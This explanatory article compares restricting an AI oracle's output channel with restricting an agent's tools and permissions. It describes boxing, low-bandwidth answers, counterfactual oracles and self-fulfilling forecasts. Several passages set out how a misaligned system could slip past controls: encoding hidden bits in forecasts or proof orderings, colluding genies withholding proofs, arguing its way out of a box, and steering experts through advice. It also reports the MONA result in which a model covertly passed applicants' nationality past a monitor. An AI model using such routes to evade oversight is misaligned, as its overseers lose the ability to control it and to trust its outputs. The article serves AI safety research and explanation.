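# Restricting an oracle's output channel versus restricting an agent's affordances

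## What do "output channel" and "affordances" mean?

An AI system can affect the world only through the things its designers or users connect it to. Some systems only return text to a person who typed a question, while others open files, run programs, send email and buy things online. People who don't fully trust a system can try to make it safer by narrowing these connections in two main ways. The older way is to keep the system to answering questions and limit the length, format or number of answers it sends through its *output channel*, the route by which they reach people or programs. The newer way is to let the system act in software but limit the tools, data, credentials and connections it can use, which researchers call its *affordances*.

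Both restrictions are forms of *capability control*, which means limiting what a system can do. The other broad strategy is to shape the system's goals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls this "alignment", which it defines as creating or modifying an AI so that it meets intended behaviour, goals and values.

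*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) collects many of the reasons why it is hard to shape an AI system's goals. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a system that equals or exceeds human intelligence in a wide variety of cognitive tasks.) In one example, a boat-racing program learned to go in circles and crash into obstacles because its designers had specified its reward slightly wrong. Greater intelligence would not fix such an error. The review summarises the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which holds that essentially any level of intelligence is compatible with any type of goal, so a very capable system could pursue a badly chosen goal very well. Many different final goals also lead to the same intermediate goals, such as preserving itself and acquiring resources. A designer who cannot check a system's goals can still decide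 what to connect the system to.

### Oracles and boxing

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, define an *oracle* as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". Bostrom first suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. The three authors turned to oracles because the general problem of a superintelligent system with flawed goals and great power to direct the future had proved considerably harder than expected. They thought an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI, but still potentially dangerous.

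The definition of an oracle covers a system's connections but not its inner workings. Everitt and colleagues note that essentially any type of AGI becomes an oracle once its interaction with the real world is constrained. The same model can therefore be an oracle in one installation but not in another where a customer has connected it to a web browser.

People disagree about whether an oracle has goals of its own. The LessWrong entry recounts an informal argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that every oracle must be driven by goals. Very few possible beliefs are correct, so a system that ends up with correct ones must have a way of selecting them, and that selection process optimises for being right. More computing power and resources would help it be right more often. So a system built only to answer well could have a reason to turn all the matter outside its box into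 computing hardware, which would kill everyone. A sceptic would question the step from selecting correct beliefs to acting to gather resources. The same entry allows for oracles without goals, such as a predictor that takes in data and returns a probability distribution over future data. Everitt and colleagues mention a proposal to study computer algebra systems, which manipulate equations, as working examples of oracles. The word covers everything from mathematical software to a superintelligence, and the case for restricting the output channel is strongest where nobody can rule out that the system has plans.

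*Boxing* means confining an AI system so that nothing leaves it except through a channel its designers chose. If anything can leave another way, the system is no longer an oracle. According to the LessWrong entry, even a confined oracle remains causally connected to the world, because it has an input for questions and information and an output for answers.

A designer therefore has two jobs. The first is to close every *side channel*, a route by which information can pass that the designer did not intend. The second is to decide what may pass through the intended channel, which is what people mean by restricting the output channel. Everitt and colleagues describe a technique relevant to both, in which engineers train a neural network in homomorphically encrypted form so that it can compute without decrypting its contents. Its predictions and actions are also encrypted, and a human operator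 who holds the secret key chooses when to decrypt them. Everitt and colleagues doubt that any box would hold a highly intelligent AGI, but they think boxing may still help to constrain more limited ones.

Suppose a pharmacist asks a system whether a customer can take two medicines together, and the system can reply only "yes", "no" or "ask a doctor". It may have worked out a great deal about the medicines, the customer and the pharmacist, but it cannot add an explanation, a request or an argument. A system that can only choose from a short list of permitted answers is a *low-bandwidth oracle*.

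### Agents and affordances

The software industry now usually uses *agent* to mean an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. (Older writing on AI risk uses the word for anything that chooses its actions to reach a goal. Yudkowsky uses this older sense when he claims that oracles are agent-like, so his claim is not about tools.) The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists memory, a computer interface and web browsers among the tools that developers give agents, and names Manus AI as a popular product that can search the web, develop software and make purchases online.

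The model at the centre of an agent only produces output, such as text. Some of that text is a request to use a tool, for example to open a file or load a page. An ordinary program around the model, called the *harness*, carries out or blocks the request and feeds the result back to the model, which then produces its next request. This loop may run for a few steps or for thousands, and no one has to look at any of them.

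The term "affordances" received a careful definition from Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, a paper from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. A system's available affordances are the "environmental resources and opportunities for affecting the world" that it has at its disposal, and access to the internet is the authors' standard example. They keep affordances apart from the abilities of the system itself, and for that purpose they divide capabilities into three sets:

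- *Absolute capabilities* are everything the system could do given any affordances at all. A chatbot that sits unloaded in cold storage still has the absolute capability to chat.
- *Contextual capabilities* are what it could do right now, with the affordances it has. A system may know perfectly well how to browse the web, but without an internet connection browsing is not among its contextual capabilities.
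- *Reachable capabilities* add whatever it could do with affordances it might obtain from where it stands. A model that cannot add two six-digit numbers, but can browse the web, can find a calculator page and add them there.

The paper also distinguishes capabilities from *propensities*, the things a system tends to do out of all those it could do. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, usually refused requests for harmful content, but users got around the refusals, which showed that it could produce such content.

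These distinctions explain how a system can become more or less dangerous without any change to the model. A model that learns offline from a fixed body of text may gain a lot of absolute capability, but during training it can do almost nothing except predict more text. Connecting the finished model to the internet greatly expands what it can do, even though the model has learned nothing new. For this reason, Sharkey and colleagues recommend that auditors review any proposal to expand a system's affordances, in addition to examining the model. The third set, reachable capabilities, is hard to account for when setting limits, because a list of an agent's current tools describes its contextual capabilities and may leave out what the agent could obtain by using them.

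Taken literally, the auditing paper's definition of affordances also covers an oracle's answers, since an answer is an opportunity to affect the world. An oracle would then be a system with exactly one affordance. It is still useful to separate the two ideas because a designer restricts an answer by controlling the form or content of a message, but restricts a tool by removing or narrowing the system's connection to it.

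In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) also distinguish affordances from *permissions*, the authorisations that determine which actions a system may take through its affordances. In one of their examples, an agent has access to a social media site and can read its posts but lacks permission to publish anything. The reverse is harmless, because an agent with permission to publish but no access to the site cannot use the permission.

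Engineers often enforce such limits with a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment that restricts which files, processes and networks a program can reach. A sandbox is an agent's closest equivalent to an oracle's box, but the agent creates files and runs code inside it, while a boxed oracle only prepares an answer. According to the Singapore document, the purpose of sandboxing agents is to contain their mistakes.

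### What the two approaches have in common

In both approaches, a system sends something across a boundary, and a person or program on the other side responds. The pharmacist's system sends one of three replies, and the pharmacist reads it and decides what to tell the customer. The shop's agent asks to open a page, the harness checks that the agent may do so, the website returns the page, and the agent uses its text in the next step. A designer limits the output channel by deciding how much the system may output and in what form, and limits affordances by deciding what the system may access or act on.

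How harm comes about depends considerably on whether a person or a computer system responds to the output. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents in use, notes that chatbots often do harm when people act on their outputs, for example by deploying malicious code that a model wrote, while agents can do harm directly, for example by hacking websites. A pharmacist who reads a chatbot's reply can hesitate, ask a colleague or ignore it, whereas a website that receives a valid request carries it out. The contrast is one of degree, since a company can also pass an oracle's answers straight to another program, and can require a person to approve an agent's more serious actions.

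Designers intend both kinds of limit to hold whatever the system is trying to do. If an agent has no permission to publish, its post will not appear, whether the agent misread its instructions, followed a stranger's instructions or had some purpose of its own. This independence is Stix and colleagues' main argument for working on affordances and permissions. They write that researchers disagree on which capabilities and propensities would allow an AI system to escape human control, which smaller abilities make up those capabilities, and at what level any of them becomes dangerous. A rule that depends on measuring these things would have to wait until researchers settle those questions, but a rule about which tools a system gets largely would not.

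The concern that a system may have the wrong goals also motivates a wider field called *AI control*, which studies how to keep AI systems safe to use even if they are misaligned, meaning that their goals differ from what their designers intended. Researchers in this field aim to contain and oversee such systems even when they are highly capable and may try to undermine their constraints.

Some doubt that a limit can work regardless of the system's goals. According to the LessWrong entry, a highly intelligent, goal-driven oracle could have a deep impact on the world even through a narrow channel, so it would be safe only if its goals were fully compatible with human ones. On that view, its designers would still have to solve the problem of shaping goals, and once they had, they would no longer need the oracle. Stix and colleagues raise a related worry about agents, that highly advanced future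 systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more affordances or permissions. Both objections arise because a restricted system can still influence the people who receive its output.

The two approaches also developed around different kinds of system. *Thinking inside the box*, published in the journal *Minds and Machines* in June 2012, was about a superintelligence that nobody had built, so its arguments had to rest on reasoning about what such a system might do. Limits on affordances are an ordinary part of running software. Their central rule is *least privilege*, under which a program gets only the access its task requires, and Stix and colleagues call it well established. It is also the first of the ten principles for managing agents that accompany *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which draws on the practice of companies that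 already sell agents. The division is not perfectly clean, because the two Apollo Research papers, which did much to define the vocabulary of affordances, are mainly about catastrophic risks. But people who deploy an agent want it to finish a job, and each tool they withhold may be one the job needs.

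## How does limiting the length, format or number of answers make an oracle safer?

A low-bandwidth oracle, such as the pharmacist's system with its three possible replies, can do serious harm through its answers only if at least one of its possible answers is harmful. Its designers may be able to check all of them in advance, and keeping answers short means there are fewer to check. A fixed format lets a program reject any answer that does not fit, and a limit on the number of answers stops the system from sending a long message in small pieces.

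All of this depends on the box working. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) proposed guidelines for building a box that would guard against information leaks, cyberattacks from inside and social engineering (manipulating people into granting access). Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume the box is perfect and consider how an oracle could still get out through its answers.

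### Length

Armstrong and O'Rourke use a very simple worst-case model in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and gets the highest possible reward if it escapes. When asked a question, it chooses one output from a set o1, o2, ..., on, e. Each of the ordinary outputs, o1 to on, ends the run with a lower reward. The output e is a message that would eventually lead people to release the oracle, perhaps through a bribe, a threat or advice with hidden consequences. An oracle that maximises its reward will choose e, so an unrestricted oracle in this model always escapes, even if nobody knows in advance what e looks like.

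The designers then give the oracle a list L of permitted answers. It would still prefer e, but e is not on the list, so it picks whichever permitted answer brings the most reward. The safety of this arrangement depends on what is on the list and not at all on the oracle's preferences. (*Containment Verification* (2026) applies the same logic to agents, with proofs that hold for every action a model's output format allows.)

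People can think through what would happen after each possible answer to a yes/no question, but longer answers have too many possibilities. A ten-character text message, at eight bits per character, has 80 bits, which allows more than a trillion trillion different messages. For general answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore suggest estimating K, the size of the smallest harmful message, and permitting only messages shorter than K. But there is no obvious way to measure K. Experiments with a weaker system might turn up no harmful message of a certain length, when a more capable system could find one.

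A simple calculation illustrates why length matters so much. Suppose that each possible message has a probability of at most p of being harmful if people read it. A message of k bits can take 2^k forms. The chance that at least one of them is harmful can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, so it is at most 2^k times p. This holds whether or not the chances are independent. If p is one in a million, the results are:

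| Length in bits | Possible messages | Upper bound on the chance that any of them is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 in a million |
| 5 | 32 | 32 in a million |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 0.1% |
| 15 | 32,768 | about 3.3% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | over 100% |

At 20 bits the bound is above 100%, so it no longer limits the estimated risk, but harm is not certain. If the chances were independent, the probability that at least one of the million or so messages is harmful would be about 65%. It could be far lower if the messages tend to be harmful or harmless together.

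The calculation considers whether any possible message is harmful because a hostile oracle would search for one that is. A system that picked messages at random would have at most a one-in-a-million chance of doing harm, however long its messages were. Extra length is dangerous because it gives a system that chooses deliberately more messages to choose from.

The weak point is p, which nobody has measured and which depends on the question. "Yes" is a harmless answer to most questions, but not to "Should we connect you to the internet?" p probably also rises with length, since a page of text can hold an argument that five bits cannot, so the true risk would grow faster than the table suggests. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020), a proposal to study oracles through the advice they give chess players, describes oracles with limited message lengths as only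 moderately promising, and likely to work for a short time at best.

Designers also have to count every difference the reader can notice. An oracle that can send five bits or stay silent has 33 options, the 32 possible messages plus silence. If it may send any message of up to five bits, it has 63 options, including silence, because the length of the message also carries information.

### Format

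The most restrictive format is a single yes or no. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) built a protocol around what he called safe questions, which a person could answer without the AI's help. In his example, a scientist has two potential cures for cancer that seem equally likely to work, each of which would take about three years to test, and asks the AI which to try first. If the answer is wrong, humanity still gets the cure three years later. The answer is only one bit, so it is hard to hide anything else in it, and a group of experts could review each question in advance.

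The protocol makes the AI much less useful, because the AI can only speed up work that people could do anyway. It also relies on experts understanding both cures well. If they miss a danger in one, a hostile AI can recommend that cure.

Multiple choice allows more useful questions while people still write every possible answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of an oracle that picks the project most likely to succeed from a list of research projects. To have a comparison, they suggest funding both the oracle's choice and another project drawn at random from the list, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice did. The assessment can be entirely subjective. A list of 32 projects lets the oracle convey only five bits, and it cannot propose a project of its own.

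Even a single number can carry a hidden message. Suppose an oracle forecasts the probability of rain, and its reward is minus the squared error, a common scoring rule. If its best estimate is 0.37 and it reports 0.37 plus some small amount d, its expected reward falls by only d squared. In a forecast with eight decimal places, the oracle could use the last four to encode any of 10,000 messages, about 13 bits, and lose at most one hundred-millionth of a point, so the scoring rule barely discourages this. Rounding limits how much the oracle can encode. A forecast to the nearest ten per cent has only 11 possible values, or about three and a half bits.

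Some long answers leave the oracle hardly any choice. If someone asks for the prime factors of a 200-digit number in ascending order, the answer runs to hundreds of bits, but only one answer is correct, and a simple program can check it and block everything else. The oracle can only supply the factors or withhold them, so it controls one bit. Safety therefore depends on how many different answers would pass the check, and length only limits how large that number can be.

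Mathematical proofs are also easy to check, but a theorem usually has many valid proofs. An oracle can add unnecessary steps or reorder steps that don't depend on each other. A proof with 20 places where two steps could come in either order has at least 2^20 valid versions, enough to carry 20 bits of other information. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Paul Christiano (2010) imagined a hostile genie in a bottle whose messages must pass through a filter that its owner controls. He worried that if the filter lets through any valid proof, the proof might also encode "some terrible threat".

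Christiano's remedy was to keep the genie's proof inside the filter, which checks it and reports to the owner only whether it is valid. The filter accepts proofs for a fixed period, such as ten minutes, and always reports at the end of it, so that the genie can't send a message through its timing. If the owner could see in which second of those ten minutes the answer arrived, the genie could convey about nine extra bits by choosing among the 600 seconds.

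Christiano showed how the owner can still get the proof by asking yes/no questions, each put to a new genie. Suppose the proof is a string of zeros and ones. The owner first asks for a proof of length 1, then of length 2, and so on until the filter reports success. If this happens at length 4, the owner then asks for a proof of length 4 that begins with 0. If the filter reports failure, the proof must begin with 1, so the owner next asks for one that begins with 10. After eight questions the owner has the whole string. It is the shortest proof the genies could find, and the first in dictionary order among those of that length, and no genie picked it for any other quality. A proof of n symbols takes about 2n questions, although Christiano noted that a more elaborate method needs only about 80 for a proof a trillion symbols long.

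A genie can't make the filter report a proof that doesn't exist, so it can deceive only by withholding one. Christiano meant to deter this by destroying any genie that failed to deliver and freeing the others into a world from which they could not affect ours. But withholding was enough to break the scheme. Suppose the shortest proof has 4 symbols, and the shortest one containing a harmful message has 9. The genies asked about lengths 4 to 8 could pretend to fail. The next could succeed at length 9, and later ones could reject every beginning that doesn't lead to the harmful version. The owner would get a valid proof that the genies had chosen together.

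This only works if some genies accept destruction for the benefit of others. Christiano first argued that a genie would never do so if it cared most about its own fate. Commenters replied that genies that reason alike might commit to a common plan, or that a genie might expect a freed successor to undo its punishment. He later added a note to the post saying that the scheme "doesn't work at all". His analysis of the channel is still useful because it shows how little a filter needs to let through. His companion post, *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), also relies on automatic checking. It describes a box that would hold an AI until the AI had changed itself into one that a program could certify as friendly.

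Simon Fischer (2024), in *How to safely use an optimizer*, proposed another way to limit an oracle's choices. He assumes that dangerous answers are much rarer than acceptable ones, because an answer that also serves a hidden purpose has to meet more conditions. The user therefore adds a random requirement that most answers fail. Suppose a problem has a billion acceptable answers, of which ten are dangerous, and the random requirement keeps one answer in 100,000. About 10,000 acceptable answers remain. Adding the chances as before, the probability that any dangerous answer remains is at most one in 10,000. The oracle can then choose freely from the remaining answers.

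Fischer admits that it isn't clear how strict to make the requirement in practice. If the oracle returns nothing, the user will be tempted to relax the requirement, and an oracle might withhold a good answer until the requirement is loose enough for a dangerous one to pass. He suggests comparing several different oracles to catch this. The method also fails if ordinary solutions to the problem are dangerous. Christiano gave the example of a world in which almost every cure for cancer would also wipe out humanity, so an oracle could give a dangerous answer without choosing it on purpose.

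Automatic checks add a risk because the checker has to process the oracle's text. An error in the checker could make it accept an invalid proof or, worse, let the oracle take control of the program. Proof checkers are fairly small programs, so they tend to have fewer errors. One commenter on Christiano's post estimated that very good code had about one error in 10,000 lines.

Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, give related reasons for starting with mathematics. Computer algebra systems already answer mathematical questions, but they have known design flaws, and a more capable AI that used one as a component might exploit those flaws to mislead its user. Sarma and Hay want to connect these systems to theorem provers, in which every step must follow from stated axioms. Users could then check answers that they now have to trust. Few questions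 outside mathematics and software can be checked this way.

### Number

A strict limit on each answer achieves little if people keep asking questions. Forty yes/no answers carry 40 bits, enough to pick out one of about 1.1 trillion messages. If p is one in a million, as in the table, people can ask at most nine yes/no questions in total while keeping the bound below one in a thousand.

Few people would build an oracle to ask it only nine questions, so Armstrong and O'Rourke add a condition on its rewards. The oracle must work in episodes, which are bounded runs. The designers settle its reward at the end of each episode, and the oracle gives no weight to anything after that. An oracle that maximizes reward over many questions could give answers that are each safe but dangerous in combination. If it maximizes only the reward for its current answer, it has no incentive to start such a series.

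A limit on message length can fail if designers combine answers from two oracles. Suppose the designers are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each oracle chooses from 32 safe messages, but together they choose from 32 times 32, or 1,024, combinations that nobody has checked. If one of these combinations would lead people to release the oracles, each oracle can send its half.

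When two oracles each give half of an answer, whether they have a reason to aim for a harmful combination depends on when they get their rewards. Suppose one of a pipeline's 1,024 segments is leaking, so that locating the leak takes 10 bits. The first oracle uses 5 bits to name a stretch of 32 segments. Engineers confirm with a pressure test that the leak is there, then reward the oracle and shut it down before asking the second one for the exact segment. The first oracle gains nothing from what happens afterwards, so its best choice is the correct stretch. If the 10 bits were instead the code to a lock that opens only when all of them are right, nobody could judge the first half until the second arrived. Both oracles would still be waiting for their rewards when people read the full message, so both could gain from an escape. Settling rewards early removes the oracles' reason to aim for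 a harmful combination, although it doesn't reduce the number of possible combinations.

In one experiment, a language model showed this kind of coordination between steps. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash process invented loan applications in two steps. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time.

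With ordinary training, in which the reward for the decision also reinforced the rewrite, the model learned to pass on the applicant's nationality secretly by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor penalised almost nothing, yet the model scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality. When the researchers rewarded each step separately, the model stopped doing this, and changing an applicant's nationality no longer affected the decisions.

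In a further test relevant to the timing of rewards, the researchers again rewarded the rewrite on its own, but this time based the reward on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The hidden code came back. A reward that depends on what a reader does with a message gives the writer a reason to influence the reader. The test shows that ordinary training can produce messages that look safe one at a time and work together, but it used a two-step task and one fairly small model, so it can't show what a superintelligent oracle would do.

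Many useful questions need a reward that depends on later events. Armstrong and O'Rourke use the example of an oracle that picks, from a list L of companies, the one whose stock will perform best over the next week. Its reward is

R(o) = (|L| - r(o)) / (|L| - 1)

where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the rank of the chosen stock at the end of the week, with 1 for the best. With 32 companies, the oracle's answer takes 5 bits. It gets 31/31, or 1, if its choice comes first and 30/31, or about 0.97, if it comes second. Tenth place brings 22/31, or about 0.71, and last place brings 0. The people then give the oracle its reward and end the episode.

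The reward helps to define the question, sometimes in a way the user didn't intend. Suppose one stock has an even chance of finishing first or last, while another is sure to finish tenth. The expected reward is 0.5 for the first stock and 0.71 for the second, so the oracle will name the second, even though that stock cannot finish first. A user who wants the likeliest winner should give a reward of 1 for first place and 0 for everything else.

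In this example, people read the answer and act on it a week before the oracle gets its reward. During that week, the answer can affect the world, including the stock's price if enough investors follow the advice. The episode has not ended, so an escape could still increase the oracle's reward. Episodic reward prevents the oracle from planning across several questions, but safety within the week still depends on the list containing no harmful answers.

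Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, closed this gap by settling all rewards before an answer can reach the outside world. Their design, called BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The AI prints text of limited length on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. An episode lasts for a fixed number of these exchanges, but ends early if the operator opens the door. BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise only the total reward for the current episode. It can't affect anything outside until the door opens, and by then that episode's rewards are settled, so gaining power outside can't increase its reward.

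This allows much longer answers, since the argument no longer requires every message to be harmless. BoMAI might well manipulate the operator to get a higher reward, but it has no incentive to make the operator carry out a plan after leaving. Cohen and colleagues also proved that, in the limit of many episodes, BoMAI earns at least as much reward as a human mentor whose behaviour it learns from. The proof assumes that the true description of the world is among the hypotheses BoMAI considers. The algorithm also needs far too much computation to run in practice. A later paper on the same design, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), stresses that the AI must also believe that outside events cannot affect its reward. It might instead conclude that its reward is the number stored in the computer, which someone could change after the episode.

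A reader of *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's forum post about the work, questioned whether designers can build a system that cares only about the current episode, and asked whether he was simply assuming that the AI would "play nice". Armstrong answered that designers give the oracle its reward function, so in theory they can make it episodic and train the oracle accordingly. That is true by definition of the oracle in his model, which maximises whatever reward it receives, but it is less certain for a trained neural network. Farquhar and colleagues point out that their method removes the incentive that training would otherwise give for plans over several steps, but does not guarantee that the model has no such plans. A model might have learned longer-term aims elsewhere in its training.

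Another commenter raised a problem that remains even if the reward is perfectly episodic. An oracle might reason that similar oracles have probably made the same choice in the same situation. If it sends its part of a harmful message, that is evidence that earlier oracles sent theirs, and that one of them may already be free and about to release it before its own episode ends. Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument does not cover this reasoning, and it isn't clear whether a superintelligent system would reason this way. Resetting the oracle after each question, which Sarma and Hay list among the proposed controls, would erase its memory of earlier answers but would not rule out this coordination, because the oracle could infer what its predecessors did from what it would do itself.

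## What harm can a restricted answer still do?

Suppose nothing leaves the box except an answer in the permitted form. People will still act on the answer, since otherwise they would have no use for an oracle. The answer can therefore lead them to do harm, even if it is short, accurate and on a list the designers approved.

### Answers that make themselves true

A forecast can bring about the event it describes. Imagine that a bank's customers all trust the same oracle, and a regulator asks it for the probability that the bank will fail this month. Either 2% or 100% would be an accurate answer. If the oracle answers 2%, the customers leave their savings where they are, and the bank has a 2% chance of failing. If it answers 100%, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails.

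A reward for accuracy may favour the worse answer. Under the squared-error rule, the oracle loses the square of the gap between its forecast and the outcome. If it answers 100%, its expected loss is zero, because the bank is then certain to fail. If it answers 2%, its expected loss is 0.02 × 0.98² + 0.98 × 0.02², or about 0.02, because the outcome remains uncertain. An oracle that allowed for the effect of its own forecast would therefore do slightly better by starting the run. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a forum post by Rubi and Johannes about what oracles might learn from their training, describes the same pull towards easily predicted outcomes and notes that the most predictable worlds may be ones in which all humans are dead.

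It is unclear whether a trained oracle would exploit the influence its forecasts have on events. Its training data would normally be historical records, which its own forecasts did not affect. An oracle that ignores its influence and one that exploits it would therefore fit the records equally well. They would start to differ only after people began to rely on their forecasts.

A short list of permitted answers does not solve the problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke write that the worst questions for a low-bandwidth oracle are those where it can make an unlikely answer likely just by giving it. They recommend questions whose correct answer doesn't depend on whether people hear it, or at least questions that are *top answer preserving*. In symbols, this means

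argmax 𝔼(R(o') | o = ∅) = argmax 𝔼(R(o'))

where o' is any answer on the list, R(o') is its reward, 𝔼 stands for the expected value, ∅ is a blank answer, and argmax picks out the answer with the highest value. In words, the answer that would be best if the oracle stayed silent must still be best when it speaks. Suppose three stocks are about to rise by 5%, 4% and 1%, and the oracle has to name the one that will rise most. If its recommendation adds half a percentage point to a stock's rise, the first stock remains the right answer. If it adds six points, whichever stock the oracle names will win, so the oracle decides the outcome.

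### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's main reply to self-fulfilling answers is the *counterfactual oracle*, which earns a reward only in the rare episodes when nobody reads its answer. After the oracle answers, a random process decides what happens. In most episodes, the system gives the oracle a reward of 0 and shuts it down, and only then do people see the answer. Occasionally, perhaps one time in a hundred, the system hides the answer from everyone. An automatic program then waits for the real outcome, compares it with the hidden answer and gives the oracle its reward. The formula is

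R = I_E S(F, o)

- F is the quantity people asked about, such as a company's share price in three months.
- o is the oracle's answer.
- E is the event that the system hides the answer, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. I_E equals 1 if this happens and 0 if it does not.
- S is a *proper scoring rule*, a formula whose expected value is highest when the answer equals the expected value of F. Minus the squared error, -(F - o)², is one example.

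Episodes in which people read the answer contribute nothing to the oracle's expected reward, which is therefore

𝔼(R) = P(E) × 𝔼(S(F, o) | E)

where P(E) is the probability of an erasure and the vertical bar means "given that". The oracle cannot change P(E), so it can only try to increase the second factor. With the squared-error rule, this factor splits into two parts:

𝔼(-(F - o)² | E) = -Var(F | E) - (𝔼(F | E) - o)²

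The variance, Var(F | E), measures how unpredictable F is when nobody reads the answer. The oracle can't reduce it, because an unread answer has no influence on F. It can only bring the last term to zero, by answering o = 𝔼(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. For the bank, that is 2%.

The same design removes the reward for escaping. A message that persuades people to release the oracle works only if they read it, and in those episodes the reward is already fixed at 0. Answers can therefore be long, and people can ask several questions at once and add up the scores. But the argument assumes that the oracle cares only about this reward, which designers can't yet guarantee for a trained neural network.

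Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the idea on 26 fictional companies. They trained a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units to forecast each company's profit. When nobody saw the forecast, company i made a profit of 26 - i, so company 20 made 6. When people did see it, the profit was 70% of that figure plus 60% of the forecast. If the network forecast 6 for company 20 and people saw the forecast, the company made 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6, or 7.8.

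The network learned only from the hidden episodes, where its error fell to zero. In the public episodes the error remained, because actual profits were 30% higher than the forecasts. An ordinary oracle that learned from public episodes would settle on 10.5 for company 20, because publishing that forecast would lead to an actual profit of 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The forecast would be correct, but much of the profit would exist only because of it. The counterfactual oracle's forecast of 6 excludes this influence, so an investor who wants to know the actual profit has to work out the effect of publication separately. The experiment shows that the reward produces the intended forecasts in a simple case. It did not test resistance to manipulation, since the network could output only a number and could not plan an escape.

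One practical objection is that an automatic program must be able to score the answer to every question. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if, after an erasure, people test the treatment without having seen the forecast, so that the program can compare the forecast with a result. A question about which of two policies is fairer has no such result. The scoring program must also resist manipulation, because it is the only reader of the answer that can affect the oracle's reward.

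Training would also be slow. Rubi and Johannes point out that the oracle learns only from the hidden answers. If the system hides one answer in a hundred, it takes about 100,000 questions to produce 1,000 training examples, and the oracle can't learn from each example until the real outcome is known.

People would also want to replace an erased answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn them not to do so by asking a second oracle the same question. If the first oracle predicts that they will, its answer will describe a world in which people read the second oracle's answer, which brings back the influence that the design was supposed to remove. Rubi and Johannes doubt that users would be so disciplined. They expect people to ask important questions repeatedly in different words, and the answers people do see could then reveal information about a hidden one.

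Several oracles can cause the same problem without anyone breaking the rules. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that nobody will read its own forecast but that people will read the other's. Suppose two such oracles forecast the profit of company 20 in the company experiment, and investors respond to the average of the forecasts they see. If the second oracle forecasts 6, the first should forecast 7.8. The second should then forecast 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 7.8, or 8.88, and the first about 9.53. The forecasts converge on 10.5, the self-fulfilling figure that a single ordinary oracle would have reached.

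Rubi and Johannes consider asking the oracle to predict a world in which it doesn't exist. But people in that world would have a reason to build another oracle and ask it the same question. A world in which nobody can build an oracle would avoid this, but it might be too different from ours for the answers to be useful. Nobody knows how to train an oracle to predict such a world, because no real episode takes place in it. Rubi and Johannes also suggest a world in which people read a much simpler program's forecasts instead of the oracle's. That would stay closer to reality, provided the oracle doesn't influence which program is chosen.

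### Choosing among acceptable answers

An oracle can also steer people without saying anything false or dangerous. Suppose a council has checked that eight sites are safe for a new power station and asks an oracle which is best. If the oracle has aims of its own, it can name the site that serves them, and the council will see only a reasonable recommendation. One such choice may matter little, but over 100 decisions with two acceptable options each, the oracle could get the option it prefers every time, while coin tosses would pick that option about 50 times.

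In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin measured how readily experts follow this kind of steering. They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference (the statistics of cause and effect) to analyse a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. The task involved four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. A coin toss determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for that option. The practitioners did not know about the coin toss.

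They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's random preferences on the four decisions alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The agent also had a random preference about the recommendation itself, but the effect of that preference was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and could have been due to chance. The agent apparently had more influence over the steps that led to the conclusion than over the conclusion itself.

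More than half of the practitioners rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. The practitioners could discuss each choice with the agent, so the result may not apply to an oracle that can only name an option. Still, it suggests that a practitioner's approval is weak evidence that the practitioner made the decision.

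### Persuasion

An oracle that can write sentences can argue for its own release. The best-known attempts to test this are Yudkowsky's AI-box role-plays, which began in 2002. Yudkowsky played a confined AI, and a volunteer who was sure that no AI could talk its way out played the gatekeeper. They exchanged text messages for at least two hours. Yudkowsky won if the volunteer agreed to let the AI out, but he could not offer the volunteer real rewards. By his own account, he won the first two games, then played three more for money and won one.

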